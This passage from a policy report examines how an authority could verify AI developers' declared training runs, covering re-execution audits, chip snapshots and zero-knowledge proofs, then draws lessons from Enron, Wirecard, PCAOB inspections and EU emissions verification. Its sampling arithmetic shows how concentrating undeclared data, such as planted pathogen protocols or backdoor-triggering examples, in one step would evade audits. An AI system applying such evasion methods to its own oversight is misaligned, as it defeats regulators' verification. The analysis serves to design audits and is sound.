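Exact results make disputes easy to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run and compares hashes of the saved states with the developer's. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the middle state, then keep halving whichever part contains the first disagreement. With 1,000 saved states, they need about ten comparisons to find where they diverged, and a judge can re-run that short stretch. Srivastava and colleagues did not cover training spread across many chips, which all large models need, and left it for future work.

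### Tests on larger models

In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, instead rewrote the basic operations so that every type of chip adds numbers in the same order. This removed the need for a rounding log but made a Llama model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower to train.

Gensyn later used the technique for a complete pre-training run. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe training a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. They hashed the model's state at every step and released the data, the code and the saved state from every 100th step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single ordinary machine, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same result. By the 6ND formula, the run took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/800 of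 the compute used to pre-train V3.

The run took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary software. The same slowdown would have raised the cost of V3's pre-training from $5.3 million to about $27 million, at DeepSeek's assumed price. An auditor who rents the same type of chip as the developer could avoid much of this cost, because the results then need to be repeatable only on that type. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

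Xia and colleagues tested random re-running directly by building a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company seals its records, then the auditor draws steps at random and repeats them. In separate tests, the researchers exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma had the developer's own machines re-run a random 1% of steps during training. A checking program also recorded a compact fingerprint of the parameters after every step, to stop the developer from secretly replacing them between steps. They tested models with up to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer. They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts that earlier work found could corrupt a model. However, they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run,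 and an auditor would have to trust that the developer couldn't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's computers.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and the auditor re-runs n of them at random. Each has a 1 − f chance of being genuine, so the chance that all n are genuine is (1 − f)^n. The auditor's chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

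detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that are false | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The formula holds if a re-run always exposes a false segment and the run has many more segments than the auditor checks. The number of re-runs doesn't depend on the length of the run, so checking for lies in 1% of the segments takes a smaller share of the compute in a longer run. Large lies take few re-runs to catch. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice the declared data by mixing undeclared documents in throughout, every segment would have been false, and a single re-run would have exposed the lie.

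Small lies are much harder to catch. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who re-runs ten steps of a 200-step job has a 41% chance of detecting the lie if ten steps are false, 23% if five are, and 5% if only one is. With a single false step, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, so the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

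A small amount of data can matter a great deal, as with the pathogen protocols in the earlier invented example. Suppose the developer in that example trained its model in the same way as Open-1B, in 80,957 steps, and included 300 undeclared protocols. If it put each one in a different step, an auditor who re-ran 300 random steps would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. But most Open-1B steps contain about 4.7 million tokens, or around 3,500 documents of average length, so the developer could fit all 300 protocols in a single step. The auditor's chance would then fall to 0.4%. The model might learn less from the protocols if they were all in one step, but Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

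These odds assume that the auditor can start from the state just before each chosen step. If a state is saved only every 100 steps, the auditor would have to repeat about 50 steps on average to check a random one. That would also check the steps along the way, but checking 300 random steps could mean repeating almost a fifth of the run.

An auditor might do better by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how sharply the model's error and parameters changed, and sampled more heavily from the top of the list. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. In a smaller model, the ranking cut the audit time needed for the same chance of selecting a false step by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% for skipped steps. The developer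 also supplies the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them.

The only sure way to catch a single false step is to check every step. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each re-run a few steps of Open-1B until they have covered the whole run. A developer with secret data couldn't invite the public to do this, so its auditor would need about as much compute to check every step as the original run used.

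### What a matching re-run leaves open

If the re-runs match, the auditor has good evidence that the declared data, code and starting parameters produced the declared model, though the sample could miss a small falsehood. A match also supports the declared token count, and therefore the parameter-based estimate of compute.

Re-running part of a training run doesn't show where the data came from. A book gives the same hash and the same training result whether the developer licensed it or pirated it. The exchanges that MiniMax extracted from Claude would also pass a re-run if MiniMax included them in its declared dataset. To check where data came from, an auditor would need contracts, download records and perhaps confirmation from the suppliers.

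A match also doesn't show that the developer described the data fairly. If the developer called its dataset "scientific articles" and the committed files included the pathogen protocols, every segment would still match. Xia and colleagues state explicitly that their system can't detect harmful data that the developer has committed to. The auditor would have to search the files for such data. The search could cover the entire dataset, because scanning a document takes far less compute than training a large model on it, but it might miss protocols that the developer had encoded or disguised.

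And a matching re-run, like any other check of a single declaration, can't reveal an undeclared run.

### Snapshots from the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed finding undeclared runs by having the chips keep records. At random times, built-in software on each AI chip would hash a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory and store the hash where the owner couldn't alter it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every hash they found, the owner would have to produce the records of a training run that led to that exact snapshot. The inspectors would then test those records much as Choi and colleagues later described.

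Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine if each chip took a snapshot about every ten days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. With a limit of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than V3's pre-training, the number rises to about 3,000 because a smaller run can use fewer chips.

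The scheme is only a design, and Shavit lists several problems to solve before it could work. The chip's software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Inspectors would also need a complete register of who owns which chips, because a developer could otherwise train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

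### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on the committed data without showing the auditor the data, the code or the model.

Existing cryptographic proof systems are too slow for large training runs. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with about 10 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a faster one that proves a single fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. These systems also convert the calculation to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so they don't prove exactly what the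 chips did.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that would avoid proving every calculation. The developer would publish hashes of the data, the training procedure and the starting parameters, and then of intermediate results as training went on. A device under the auditor's control would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a computation. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would privately repeat the calculation for each one and prove that a random sample of the numbers was correct. By the same sampling formula, a check of 4,605 numbers would miss an error affecting 1% of all the numbers only once in about 10^20 attempts.

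The proof could also keep a running total of FLOP and fail if it exceeded a preset limit, which would suit an exempted run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working demonstration would take about three years.

They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the backwards part of each training step, for a model of useful size. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it couldn't verify V3 or R1. At a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, summarised in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants were still discussing verifying training as a direction for future research.

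## Financial statement audits from Enron to Wirecard

Verifying a training run by repeating it or by cryptographic proof is still mostly a research topic, but outside auditors have checked company accounts for well over a century. Investigators have examined the auditors' worst failures in detail.

### How a financial audit works

When a company's managers prepare its accounts, they make claims that auditors call assertions. Suppose a company reports that customers owe it €100 million. Its managers are asserting that these debts exist, that the company has the right to collect them, that none are missing from the accounts, and that the customers will probably pay. Each assertion needs different evidence. A letter from a customer can confirm that a debt exists, but it doesn't show that the customer can pay.

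The auditor starts by learning how the company earns its money and where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. If managers get bonuses for higher sales, they have a reason to invent sales, so the auditor tests sales more heavily.

The auditor then tests internal controls, the company's own procedures for preventing errors. For example, a company might require a signed delivery note before it sends an invoice, and the auditor can pick some invoices and look for the notes. If the control works, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions, usually the largest ones and a sample of the rest. If 1% of invoices are fake, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one. The same arithmetic applies to re-running training segments.

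Auditors check important balances through confirmation, which means asking an outside party, such as a bank or customer, to state the balance. The outside party replies directly to the auditor so the company can't alter the answer. Confirmation works only if the auditor establishes the outside party's identity and contact details without relying on the company.

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives one of four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the picture is fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

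A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. It isn't a guarantee that there was no fraud. The auditor isn't looking for thefts too small to matter to readers, and auditing standards accept that even a properly conducted audit may miss a large fraud if the people involved forge documents and lie consistently. Fraud by senior managers is especially hard to find because they can override the controls the auditor has tested.

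### Enron and Andersen's consulting fees

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also its consultant. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 107-70*, a report on the role of Enron's board in the collapse, the company paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing in 2000. Andersen did internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of its most complex transactions, then audited the results. Enron called this an "integrated audit".

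These transactions included the Raptors, four entities that were supposed to cover Enron's losses if certain investments fell in value. The accounting required an outsider to have money at risk in them. That money came from LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's own finance chief, Andrew Fastow. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor on the promise of getting $40 million back within six months, so it risked very little. In practice, the Raptors depended on Enron's own shares, so they couldn't cover the losses when the investments and the share price fell together.

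Andersen charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors. In 2001 the firm decided that the accounting method it had recommended for them broke the rules, and the correction cut Enron's reported equity by $1.2 billion.

Some people at Andersen had been worried about Enron for some time. In March 2001, at Enron's request, the firm removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Board members told Senate investigators that Andersen had never passed its concerns on to them, but they had made little effort to find out. None of the audit committee members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the committee's chairman whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, he replied that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

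An investigation by Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. Andersen's C. E. Andrews dismissed this as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shift the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The board did have an interest in blaming its auditor, but the Senate report faulted both the board and Andersen.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the partners and local office that depended on Enron had more to lose. Logothetis, the head of the US audit regulator, drew a similar lesson in June 2026 (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). He recalled that critics had concluded that even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm had no reliable way to make sure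 it prevailed.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed the auditor's position in several ways.

**Consulting.** An auditor of a US-listed company may no longer keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or make management decisions for it. Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them. The ban would have ended much of Andersen's other work for Enron, but Andersen would still have earned its $25 million audit fee, which also gave it a reason to keep Enron happy.

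In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the engagement after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. A 2014 European Union law goes further and generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member countries may allow extensions. A new firm has no reason to defend its predecessor's judgments, but it also knows less about the client.

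An audit committee of independent directors, rather than managers, must hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The company still pays the auditor, so this is a milder change than the one researchers tested in Gujarat, where someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

**Inspection.** The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, set their standards, inspect their work and discipline them. Before then, American accountants had largely supervised one another.

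An authority could adapt most of these rules for training runs. For example, it could bar an auditor from selling the developer advice on making training more efficient. None of the rules would help much with an independent auditor who accepts bad evidence, which is closer to what happened at Wirecard.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for merchants. For some customers, it handed the processing to partner companies called third-party acquirers. By 2014 this outsourced business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and three-quarters of its EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit. These figures come from *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), which the accounting firm Rödl & Partner wrote for a German parliamentary inquiry. The investigators spent a month on the files of Wirecard's auditor, EY, concentrating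 on the audits for 2014 to 2016, and gave no overall verdict on those audits.

EY understood how important the partners were and brought in its own forensic specialists to look into them, but it accepted weak evidence. In the 2014 audit, it wrote to a group of customers who supposedly owed €11.3 million and received confirmation for only 10% of that amount. For the rest, it obtained internal memos from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer.

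Three of the partner companies did reply, and confirmed debts totalling €128.4 million with no discrepancies. An accomplice would send the same reply as an honest partner with perfect records. EY also looked for actual payments. It found €23 million meant to settle a debt owed by one partner, PayEasy, but the money had come from a different company in Singapore. The auditors noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but recorded no further work on it in their files.

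In 2016 a whistleblower accused Wirecard of fraud. On 29 March 2017 EY warned the company that it would qualify its audit opinion unless it quickly received evidence on more than 20 open questions. It received mostly oral and written statements from Wirecard's management board. Some of the memos supporting the value of debts had been in use since 2014. Confirmations for another €6.2 million arrived on 4 April, and the person who had signed one of them also held a position at PayEasy. On 5 April EY gave the group accounts a clean opinion.

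Rödl & Partner point out that EY's planning slides for the 2016 audit ranked a company's internal documents below evidence from outsiders. They also argue that an auditor who keeps getting important evidence at the last minute should become more suspicious. EY's forensic team, which finished in April 2018, found transactions and connections that could support the whistleblower's allegations, but said its findings neither confirmed nor refuted the allegations. The audit team recorded no findings that affected the accounts.

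The fraud was exposed by problems with cash that Wirecard said trustees were holding for it in connection with the partner business. Wirecard's *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020), a stock market notice of 18 June, disclosed that EY couldn't obtain enough evidence for €1.9 billion in these accounts, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet total. There were signs that someone had sent EY false balance confirmations. The notice added that lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if Wirecard didn't have certified accounts by the next day, so EY's refusal to sign immediately put that funding at risk. Four days later, Wirecard's *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) conceded that the money probably did not exist.

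According to press reports at the time, EY had for years relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank directly. A trustee's confirmation is reliable only if the trustee is. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, wrote that the auditors might have uncovered the fraud years sooner by asking the bank. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years (Reuters, *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal*, 2023). The regulator also sanctioned five individual auditors.

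### Sham audits at BF Borgers

EY collected a great deal of evidence but judged it badly, whereas BF Borgers, a small American firm with hundreds of clients, often didn't collect evidence. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, charged the firm and its owner with "massive fraud". It accused them of deliberately and systematically failing to follow PCAOB standards in audits and reviews that went into more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023 (SEC, 2024).

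BF Borgers fabricated its audit files to make it look as if it had done the work. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous period's papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm falsely stated in its reports, which appeared in more than 500 filings, that its work met auditing standards, according to CFO Dive. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC, Compliance Week reported.

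The clients' accounts may have been accurate, but investors had no independent reason to believe them. An authority that collected signed opinions on training runs without ever looking at the files behind them would be exposed to the same fraud. The fraud would take little work, since a firm could copy the working papers from one run to the next.

### Inspecting the auditors

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and examine the files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They don't repeat the audits. The firm then has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board issues the final one.

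The figure that people quote most often is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a part of the inspection report. It is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without sufficient appropriate evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
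|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **These four ("Big Four") together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

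These rates measure deficient audits, not false accounts. An auditor who never checked a company's stock of goods has done a deficient audit even if every item was in the warehouse. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated. The rates also don't describe all of a firm's audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. But they can understate problems too, because inspectors examine only parts of each file, and a complete file can still contain a forged confirmation.

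The public also doesn't see everything the inspectors find. By law, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's 2026 report on KPMG. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but clients and investors don't know about them in the meantime.

EY told Ho and Flook that its improvement in 2025 was a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) was sceptical. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, while continuing the earlier trend would have brought it to between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random draws, which they are not, so a change in how inspectors picked them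 could also explain some of the fall.

The post's main suspicion is that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Its evidence is circumstantial. The four reports carry dates spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The PCAOB also published no study explaining the improvement, though it had published one the year before. The post admits that this is speculation, but because the process is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the firms' audits improved or the inspections became more lenient.

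### The PCAOB in 2026

The board has been under political pressure since 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have folded it into the SEC, though the Senate dropped the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chairman called the board's mission "crucial" but said regulators should not place excessive burdens on businesses.

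Enforcement had already fallen in 2025, when the board brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

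Logothetis, who became chairman in 2026, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to test whether that system works. The argument is that inspectors now judge a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample. That is a weakness, but a system can be well designed and still work poorly in practice, so much depends on how many individual audits inspectors continue to examine. In November the board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

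Logothetis says inspections have contributed meaningfully to better audits, and academic research gives some support. For years some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. These measures are indirect, and neither study counted the frauds auditors caught.

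### What accountants can cross-check and AI auditors can't

Double-entry bookkeeping gives accountants an advantage. A company that sells €1 million of goods on credit records the amount twice, as revenue and as a debt owed by the customer. When the customer pays, the debt falls and cash rises. Anyone who invents a sale must therefore also invent a debt, and eventually either invent the cash or explain why the customer never paid. Wirecard eventually accounted for its false profits by claiming to hold €1.9 billion in a bank, a claim that could be checked with the bank.

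The customer and the bank also keep their own books. A training run has no such counterparty if the developer owns its data centre. Chip makers can confirm how many chips they sold to the developer, and an electricity company can confirm how much power it supplied, but no outsider takes part in the training run itself. If the developer rents its chips, an auditor can compare the cloud provider's records with the developer's. Compute used in one period also leaves no balance to carry into the next. If the developer deletes the log of a finished job and the saved model states, little evidence may remain to contradict its declaration.

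The usual direction of cheating also differs. Enron and Wirecard wanted to look richer than they were, so an auditor could pick an asset from their lists and ask to see it. A developer with a compute limit would want its total to look smaller. The auditor would then have to check whether the developer's list is complete, and can't do that by picking items from it. Accountants looking for hidden debts start with evidence from outside the books, such as payments made after the end of the year, and check whether each one matches a recorded debt.

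An authority could copy this by making developers account for all their chip time, not just the time spent on the declared run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer declares 2.7 million for an exempted run, it would have to assign the other 4.5 million to named jobs, repairs or idle time. To hide a second run, it would have to invent other work to fill those hours, and the auditor could pick some of that work and ask for its results. The electricity bill would show whether supposedly idle chips had been busy. The method would work only for data centres the auditor knows about, and a developer that serves a popular model could hide some training among millions of genuine user requests.

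Wirecard shows that outside evidence can also be unreliable. An auditor checking a training run should get the electricity supplier's contact details from public sources and find out who owns any data centre company that confirms the developer's figures.

### Few audit firms and few AI developers

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, so a large company has little choice of auditor. If one of the four already audits it and two others do consulting work that the law forbids its auditor to do, only one is left to take over the audit, unless the company ends a consulting contract. Rules on consulting and rotation depend on another firm being available.

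Regulators also find it hard to punish a firm that many large companies need. The SEC could permanently shut BF Borgers out of the market because its clients could find other auditors, though with some trouble. Andersen's collapse reduced the Big Five to four, and losing another would leave hundreds of large companies looking for an auditor among the remaining three. The German regulator's ban on EY let the firm keep its existing clients. A firm that knows it won't lose its licence has less to fear from doing bad work, although it can still face fines, lost clients and, in some countries, lawsuits.

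The market for training run audits would have few developers and few auditors. Suppose five developers held exemptions and three accredited firms had the engineers to audit them. On average, each developer would provide more than half of its auditor's income from this work, a much greater dependence than Andersen had on Enron. Forced rotation would also expose the confidential methods of most of the leading developers to every audit firm after a few rotations.

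Accrediting more firms would reduce the dependence, but smaller firms may do worse audits. BDO and Grant Thornton had inspection deficiency rates several times higher than the Big Four's in 2025, and BF Borgers was one of the smaller firms that competition is meant to encourage. An authority might do better to assign auditors to developers itself and pay them from a common levy. The PCAOB is funded by a fee on listed companies and brokers, so no single audit firm can cut off its funding. But the SEC sets the fee, and reduced it by 18.4% for 2026.

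## Emissions verification in the EU carbon market and the UN offset scheme

An auditor of a training run would have to certify a physical quantity rather than a sum of money, as private firms already do in carbon markets. In the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), power plants, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They save money by reporting fewer tonnes, just as a developer with a compute limit would benefit from reporting fewer operations. An accredited firm called a verifier therefore checks each company's emissions report before the regulator relies on it.

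### A power plant's year

Consider an invented power plant that burns natural gas. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the plant needs the authority's approval for its monitoring plan before the year starts. The plan sets out how the plant will work out its emissions, usually with this formula:

emissions = energy in the fuel burned × emission factor × oxidation factor

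The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns completely. If the plant burns 10,000 terajoules of gas at 56.1 tonnes per terajoule, and all the carbon burns, it emits 561,000 tonnes.

Regulation (EU) 2018/2066, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2024), lists what the plan must contain. The plant must prove how accurate its meters are, assess where errors could enter its figures, and name the post responsible for each procedure. It must also keep its data and assumptions in a form that lets the verifier and the authority reproduce the calculation.

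The regulation has a test for whether a better meter is worth the money. If the plant's gas meter has an uncertainty of 2% and the strictest standard is 1.5%, the difference is 0.5% of 561,000 tonnes, or 2,805 tonnes. At the regulation's price of €80 a tonne, the improvement is worth €224,400 a year. The plant can refuse to buy the better meter on grounds of cost only if it would cost more than that.

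During the year, the plant reads its meters and checks at least annually that they are still accurate enough. It must count emissions from start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies as well as normal running. It needs the authority's approval to burn a new fuel or change how it measures emissions. If it isn't sure whether a change needs approval, it must follow both the old and new monitoring plans until the authority decides. When a meter fails, the plant must use the most accurate method still available, or a cautious estimate, and notify the authority.

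The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) governs the verifier's work. The verifier first analyses where the plant's figures could be wrong and how well the plant's own controls would catch errors, then decides what to test. It traces the annual total back to the original readings, repeats calculations, and compares the figures with outside sources, such as the gas supplier's invoices. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if it finds errors, so that it doesn't lose money by investigating them.

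The verifier also visits the plant to examine the meters, interview staff and look for sources of emissions that the plan leaves out. The authority can let a verifier skip the visit at certain simple plants, but not in the verifier's first year there, after a significant change to the plan, or if it made no visit in the previous two years. Before the verifier issues its opinion, a qualified reviewer who took no part in the work examines the whole file.

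The opinion gives reasonable assurance that the report contains no material misstatement. The materiality level is 5% of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger ones. At the hypothetical plant, 2% is 11,220 tonnes, worth about €900,000 at €80 a tonne. The verifier can treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances.

These percentages don't include the uncertainty of the meters, because the regulation defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error beyond the measurement uncertainty that the authority has already permitted. The ETS therefore needs both the monitoring plan, which limits how inaccurate the meters can be, and the materiality level, which limits misstatements in the reports.

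The plant must submit the verified report by 31 March and surrender its allowances by 30 September. If it surrenders too few, it pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne, and its name is published. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency also requires an improvement report by 30 June if the verifier's report lists unresolved errors or recommendations.

A plant gains little by submitting no report or one that its verifier won't approve, because the competent authority then makes its own conservative estimate of the plant's emissions (Better Regulation, *Article 70 Determination of emissions by the competent authority*). European Commission guidance (2016) similarly requires a plant with missing data to choose substitute figures that avoid underestimating its emissions.

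### How the EU supervises verifiers

The plant chooses and pays its verifier, so the ETS has the same basic conflict of interest as financial auditing. Its rules resemble the auditing rules that followed Enron. A verifier can't help write the plant's monitoring plan or build the system that records its emissions, and it can't share owners, managers or finances with the plant. It must also be independent of organisations that trade allowances.

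The original 2018 rules limited how long a lead auditor could work for the same airline, but not for the same plant. Under the amended rules (EUR-Lex, 2021), a lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row must take a three-year break from it. The auditor's firm can keep verifying the plant, but it must consider each year whether its independence is at risk.

A national accreditation body accredits firms as verifiers for particular activities, so a firm that can assess a gas plant can't automatically assess an aluminium smelter. The EU's carbon border levy also has separate accreditation for different groups of goods, according to EUR-Lex. An authority for training runs could likewise accredit a firm for pre-training but not for reinforcement learning, where the compute is harder to count.

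Accreditation lasts up to five years. Each year, the accreditation body visits the verifier, examines a sample of its files and watches some of its staff at work. It must suspend a verifier for a serious breach, and withdraw accreditation if the verifier deliberately gives false information. The authority that receives the emissions reports can also ask to see the verifier's files. A firm that copied old working papers, as BF Borgers did, would find the copying harder to hide from assessors who joined a site visit.

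### Evidence on the EU system

A 2015 report by the European Court of Auditors criticised the second phase of the ETS, which ran from 2008 to 2012. According to Carbon Pulse's summary, the report found that monitoring and verification were poorly harmonised across the EU, and that authorities didn't check verifiers adequately and made too few on-the-spot checks at plants. Authorities therefore had less reason to trust the reported emissions than they would appear to have from the verifiers' approval, though the figures weren't necessarily wrong.

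EU-wide regulations on monitoring and verification have applied since 2013, and the current rules on accreditation and site visits are stricter than those the Court examined. According to the Commission's annual reports, companies responsible for about 99% of emissions regularly surrender enough allowances. This is good evidence that companies pay for the emissions they report, but a plant that underreported its emissions by 10% would still count as compliant if it surrendered allowances for the amount it reported.

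In some industries, the physical facts make large lies about emissions difficult. A gas supplier wants payment for every unit it delivers, so it has the opposite interest from a plant that wants to understate its gas use. National law also often regulates suppliers' billing meters. Figures the plant produces itself, such as the carbon content of a coal sample, are the hardest to check from outside.

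Verifiers have particularly good outside evidence for airlines, because they can check an airline's list of flights for omissions against data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Nobody keeps a comparable record of all large training runs.

In some cases the EU now relies on an automatic system instead of a verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) covers, among other things, the warming that aircraft cause other than through carbon dioxide, such as through condensation trails. An airline's report on these effects counts as verified if a computer system built or approved by the Commission fills it in without any input or changes from the airline. For larger airlines, a verifier still checks that the flights match those in the emissions report. An authority could treat compute readings the same way if they came from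 equipment the developer couldn't alter, but that equipment would first have to be developed.

### Credits for emissions that never happened

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a UN scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in which projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing emissions. Rich countries and their companies could buy the credits and count them toward their own targets. Each project hired private, UN-accredited firms to assess it before it joined the scheme and later to check the reductions it claimed.

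The number of credits came from a subtraction:

credits = emissions without the project − emissions with the project

Suppose a wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year in a country whose other power stations emit 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The credits save 90,000 tonnes a year if the owners would not have built the farm without them, and nothing if they would have built it anyway, but the farm's electricity meter gives the same reading in both cases.

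Under the UN offset scheme, a project counted as "additional" if it would not have gone ahead without the credits. A verifier could inspect a wind farm and its meter, but had to judge additionality from financial forecasts and statements about the owners' plans, mostly supplied by the owners.

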